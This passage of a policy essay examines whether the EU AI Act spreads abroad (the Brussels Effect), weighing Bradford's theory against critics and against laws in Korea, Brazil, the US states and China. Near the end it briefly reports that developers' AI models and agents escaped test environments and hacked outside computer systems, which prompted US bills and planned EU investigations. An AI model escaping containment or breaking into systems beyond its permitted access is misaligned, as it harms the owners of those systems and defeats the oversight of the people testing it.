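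A worldwide effect may be more likely for the marking of AI-generated content than for chatbot notices. An image generated in Texas can easily end up in Berlin, so marking images only for users in Europe works less well than showing a chatbot notice only to those users. About 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on such marking by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories also mark what their American users generate.

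It will take longer to see whether hiring tools and medical devices can be kept separate for Europe, because the high-risk duties don't apply to them yet. Most of the technical standards are also unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. Until the others are ready, a manufacturer can't estimate with much confidence what a separate European version would cost.

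## Enforcement, foreign governments, and competition from the United States and China

Bradford expects governments as well as companies to spread European rules. Whether governments do depends more on politics, including what the United States and China offer instead, than on the cost of making two versions of a product.

### Three models and two contests

Bradford's book *Digital Empires* describes her three models in more detail. The market-driven American model favors free speech and an open internet. A typical example is Section 230, the law that shields platforms such as YouTube from liability for most of what their users post. The state-driven Chinese model uses surveillance, censorship and propaganda to keep the Communist Party in control. The rights-driven European model is meant to protect individuals and democracy, and to spread the gains of the digital economy fairly.

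These are general tendencies, and Bradford allows for exceptions. In Hendrix's *Digital Empires* (2023), an interview that shares its title with her book, she noted that American venture capital had helped build China's technology giants. Huq accepts that she is careful, but complains that allowing for exceptions makes her claim hard to test, because she can treat any counterexample as one. He also thinks the American government was never as hands-off as the label suggests, since public money helped build Silicon Valley. Bradford sees a more recent change, and told the consultancy Sogeti that Washington's chip subsidies, export limits and equity stakes in companies sometimes made it look "more Beijing than Beijing".

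Governments compete with each other over whose regulatory model will spread, which Bradford calls the horizontal contest. In the vertical contest, each government tries to control the technology companies. She thinks democracies could lose the horizontal contest by failing to control the companies, because other countries might conclude that only authoritarian governments can do so. China can pass rules and enforce them when it wants to, while Congress passes few and the EU struggles to enforce those it has.

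Other countries don't have to choose a single model, and Bradford told Hendrix that many take elements of each. India's privacy law, for example, follows the GDPR in many ways but adds strict rules on keeping data in the country, which she compared to China's. In December 2023, she told the Associated Press that other countries would probably emulate many aspects of the AI Act without copying every provision. This cautious forecast doesn't specify how much a law must borrow from the Act to count as following it.

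Bradford explains China's appeal mostly in practical terms. Through its Digital Silk Road programme, China builds fairly good, affordable networks and data centres across Asia, Africa and Latin America. A government struggling with crime may care more about cheap surveillance cameras than about who else can see the footage. Authoritarian governments also like China's evidence that a country can innovate without political freedom.

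In her 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, Bradford suggested that generative AI might weaken this appeal because censorship limited the data available to Chinese developers. Later developments have made this argument less convincing. Crum (2025) noted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek had greatly raised China's confidence, and Bradford now speaks of China's gains with open-source AI.

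Chinese technology can spread without Chinese law. A Kenyan firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers isn't subject to Beijing's censorship rules, although the model may still avoid topics its developer trained it to avoid. That avoidance would be a small "Beijing Effect", to use Huq's term. Huq asks why Bradford expects companies to follow European rules worldwide rather than those of China, which also has an enormous market.

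### What counts as European influence

Huq's main objection is that Bradford merges two predictions: that other democracies will adopt rules the EU wrote, and that they will regulate technology more than they used to, wherever they get the rules. Bradford's argument that scandals have discredited the American model supports only the second, because a government that has lost faith in self-regulation can write its own law. The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection differs from EU law on most points, yet Huq thinks a determined analyst could find enough similarities to credit the EU with influencing it.

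This objection seems right, and it applies to Bradford's August 2025 essay, where she wrote that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were all working on AI laws. That is evidence that the Trump administration's approach was unusual among large democracies, but it doesn't show that the others were following Europe.

Huq also argues that copying is weak evidence of power. China's privacy law repeats some of the GDPR's terms, but only where this suits the Communist Party. The EU also gains little when another country borrows its drafting. As Huq puts it, "the GDPR has no regiments". His argument is a good reason to be wary of calling the EU an empire, but it is a weaker objection to Bradford's forecast about rules. If Brazilians gain a right to challenge an algorithm's decision because their legislators copied the EU, European law has affected them whether or not the EU benefits.

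Crum explains similar laws differently, using the theory of "experimentalist governance", in which several governments face the same uncertain problem, try different rules, watch each other's results and borrow what seems to work. The EU would then be one participant among many. He notes that the AI Act leaves much of its detail to later standards and combines two quite different systems of supervision. A foreign legislature would have trouble copying a law this unfinished, though Crum thinks the bans are an exception.

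The EU has borrowed too. Its definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so two laws with similar definitions may have the same source. Crum based his forecast on the Act's text and the AI market and didn't test it against foreign laws. He also treats his theory and Bradford's as two ends of a spectrum, so evidence of some copying wouldn't refute him.

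Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry that a country that copies the AI Act may also copy a workaround for the EU's limited powers, even if its own constitution would let it protect rights directly. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Those methods suit machines that might injure someone, because engineers can estimate the likelihood and severity of an injury. They work less well for discrimination or surveillance, where the harm may build up from many small acts and be hard to measure.

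Almada and Radu question whether the Brussels Effect is desirable, and they expected a limited one. They were more worried about companies, which might treat compliance with the Act as proof that they respect people's rights, than about foreign legislators, who can more easily add what the EU left out.

### The record abroad

South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to supporting Bradford's argument. It passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, and she described it as "a version" of the EU's law. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring and lending, and requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI. But it has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Much of the law aims to promote the Korean AI industry.

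The Korean rules also set a threshold for extra safety duties at 10²⁶ training calculations. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10²⁵, while President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting rules. Korea seems to have combined a partly European structure with an American threshold and its own industrial policy, which fits Crum's theory at least as well as Bradford's.

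Brazil's bill borrows more from the AI Act. It sorts AI by risk, bans some uses and puts heavier duties on high-risk systems. It would also give people affected by AI individual rights and require developers to pay for copyrighted training material, so it addresses part of Almada and Radu's concern. The Brazilian Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Privacy Laws & Business cites Chile as another case of substantial emulation.

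Counting proposed bills can overstate how many countries will adopt AI laws. Canada's government proposed an AI law in 2022, with duties for "high-impact" systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was suspended before an election. In August 2025, Bradford still listed Canada among the countries working on AI laws.

Colorado's 2024 law is the best American example of the AI Act's influence, and Huq concedes that the Act served as a model for it. Like the EU, Colorado set duties in advance for high-risk systems. But its central duty was to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", an idea rooted in American civil rights law. Legislators later moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the original text is better evidence of what they borrowed than of what companies have had to do.

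California and New York passed laws in 2025 regulating the most powerful AI models. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, much as the EU does. But its law uses the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and it followed the governor's veto of a stricter bill and a report by experts he had appointed. Domestic politics probably shaped the law more than the EU's rules did.

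The Act has had even less influence on China's AI rules. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI took effect between March 2022 and August 2023, before the EU had agreed on a final text. Some serve censorship, while others protect consumers or intellectual property. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, almost a year before the EU's marking requirement applied.

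CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that foreign governments like the EU's language of "trustworthy AI" but prefer lighter rules for particular sectors, because the Act imposes large costs before a product goes on sale. It adds that a scandal could lead them to return to the EU's model. Events in the United States partly tested that idea in 2026.

### Washington's reversals

Bradford's 2023 essay gave three reasons why the United States might move closer to Europe. Support for regulation was growing among both experts and the public. Washington might rather write rules jointly with the EU than let the EU regulate American companies alone. The United States and the EU also both feared China's growing influence. But she also said that lobbying, a dysfunctional Congress and the race with China might keep things as they were.

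Bradford's caveat has held up better than her prediction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American AI in his first week back in office, and Vice President JD Vance then told the EU that its digital rules had made it late to the AI race. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, calls this campaign against regulation a "crusade" in both the United States and Europe.

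Two of the factors Bradford cited had the opposite effect. The EU's power over American companies angered the US government rather than making it more cooperative, and officials used competition with China as an argument against regulation.

Federal policy shifted again on 29 September 2026, when Trump and leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Members of Congress have also made three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

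Like the EU's code of practice, the accord calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models. But the bills contain tools that the AI Act lacks. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The bills came after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Those disclosures seem likelier than Europe's example to have prompted the bills, and American legislators seem to have written their own rules instead of borrowing Europe's.

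If Schiff's bill passed, the United States would regulate the release of new models more strictly than the EU does. Under Bradford's theory, companies that wanted a single global standard would then follow the US rule.

### Whether Brussels will enforce its rules

Bradford acknowledged to Hendrix that enforcement of the GDPR had been "deficient". Large technology companies could treat fines as a cost of doing business in Europe. Compliance was relatively more expensive for small companies, which strengthened the large ones. By 2026 regulators had imposed more than 2,500 GDPR fines totaling about €6 billion, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* That averages about €2.4 million each.

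In January 2024 Bradford warned that it would mean little for Europe's regulatory model to prevail over its rivals if the rules didn't change markets. She also saw little prospect of a treaty achieving that change instead. Later that year the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature, but China hasn't joined and the text leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they apply it to companies.

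By the time of the Sogeti interview, after the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, Bradford thought the "high-water mark" of Europe's regulatory leadership had passed. She blamed American hostility and a growing belief within Europe, encouraged by Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, that regulation was hurting its economy. She said that reopening the AI Act so soon could damage the EU's credibility while other governments were still drafting their laws.

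More importantly for her theory, she also said in that interview that companies used to apply the toughest standard everywhere to keep things simple, but that this standard now "might earn them punishment elsewhere". They might therefore need separate versions for different regions. In the earlier worked example, applying the European rule abroad would cost the company €20 million, and a separate version would cost €60 million. The company would split its product if American retaliation raised the first cost above €60 million.

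It is unclear how much American pressure contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that the lack of preparation wasn't the only cause. It cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after pushback from large technology companies, and notes that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had linked tariff relief to changes in digital rules.

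But in April 2026 another American official, Jacob Helberg, blamed "90 percent of issues" in EU–US cooperation on AI and competitiveness on the Digital Markets Act. According to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, the Omnibus did not change that law. If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, changing that law first would have made more sense. European companies also wanted looser AI rules, and the technical standards were late. American pressure probably contributed to a delay that already had support in Europe.

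American hostility may also have the opposite effect over time. In *Digital sovereignty*, Burwell and Propp (2026) found that it had so far sped up Europe's efforts to depend less on Silicon Valley.

The delay also counts against part of Huq's account. He argues that the EU can regulate harshly because it has few large technology companies to object and leaves most enforcement to national authorities. But European companies objected to the AI rules and got much of what they wanted.

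His point about enforcement is stronger for high-risk systems, which national authorities will mostly supervise. The Commission supervises general-purpose models. The most important power it gained in August 2026 is probably the power to restrict a model's access to the market, because a company can't treat losing European customers as a routine expense. This arrangement avoids the GDPR's reliance on national regulators, but the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which gives it reasons to enforce the rules less strictly.

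The first serious test may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

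If the Commission does have jurisdiction, this is a promising case for a de facto Brussels Effect. A developer usually tests a model before releasing it anywhere, and it can't contain the same test more securely for Europeans than for Americans, so any improvement the Commission obtained would protect people everywhere. But Anthropic and OpenAI have also made safety commitments to the White House, and Congress is considering binding rules, so the clearest evidence of European influence would be a change that the Commission demanded and nobody in the United States had asked for.
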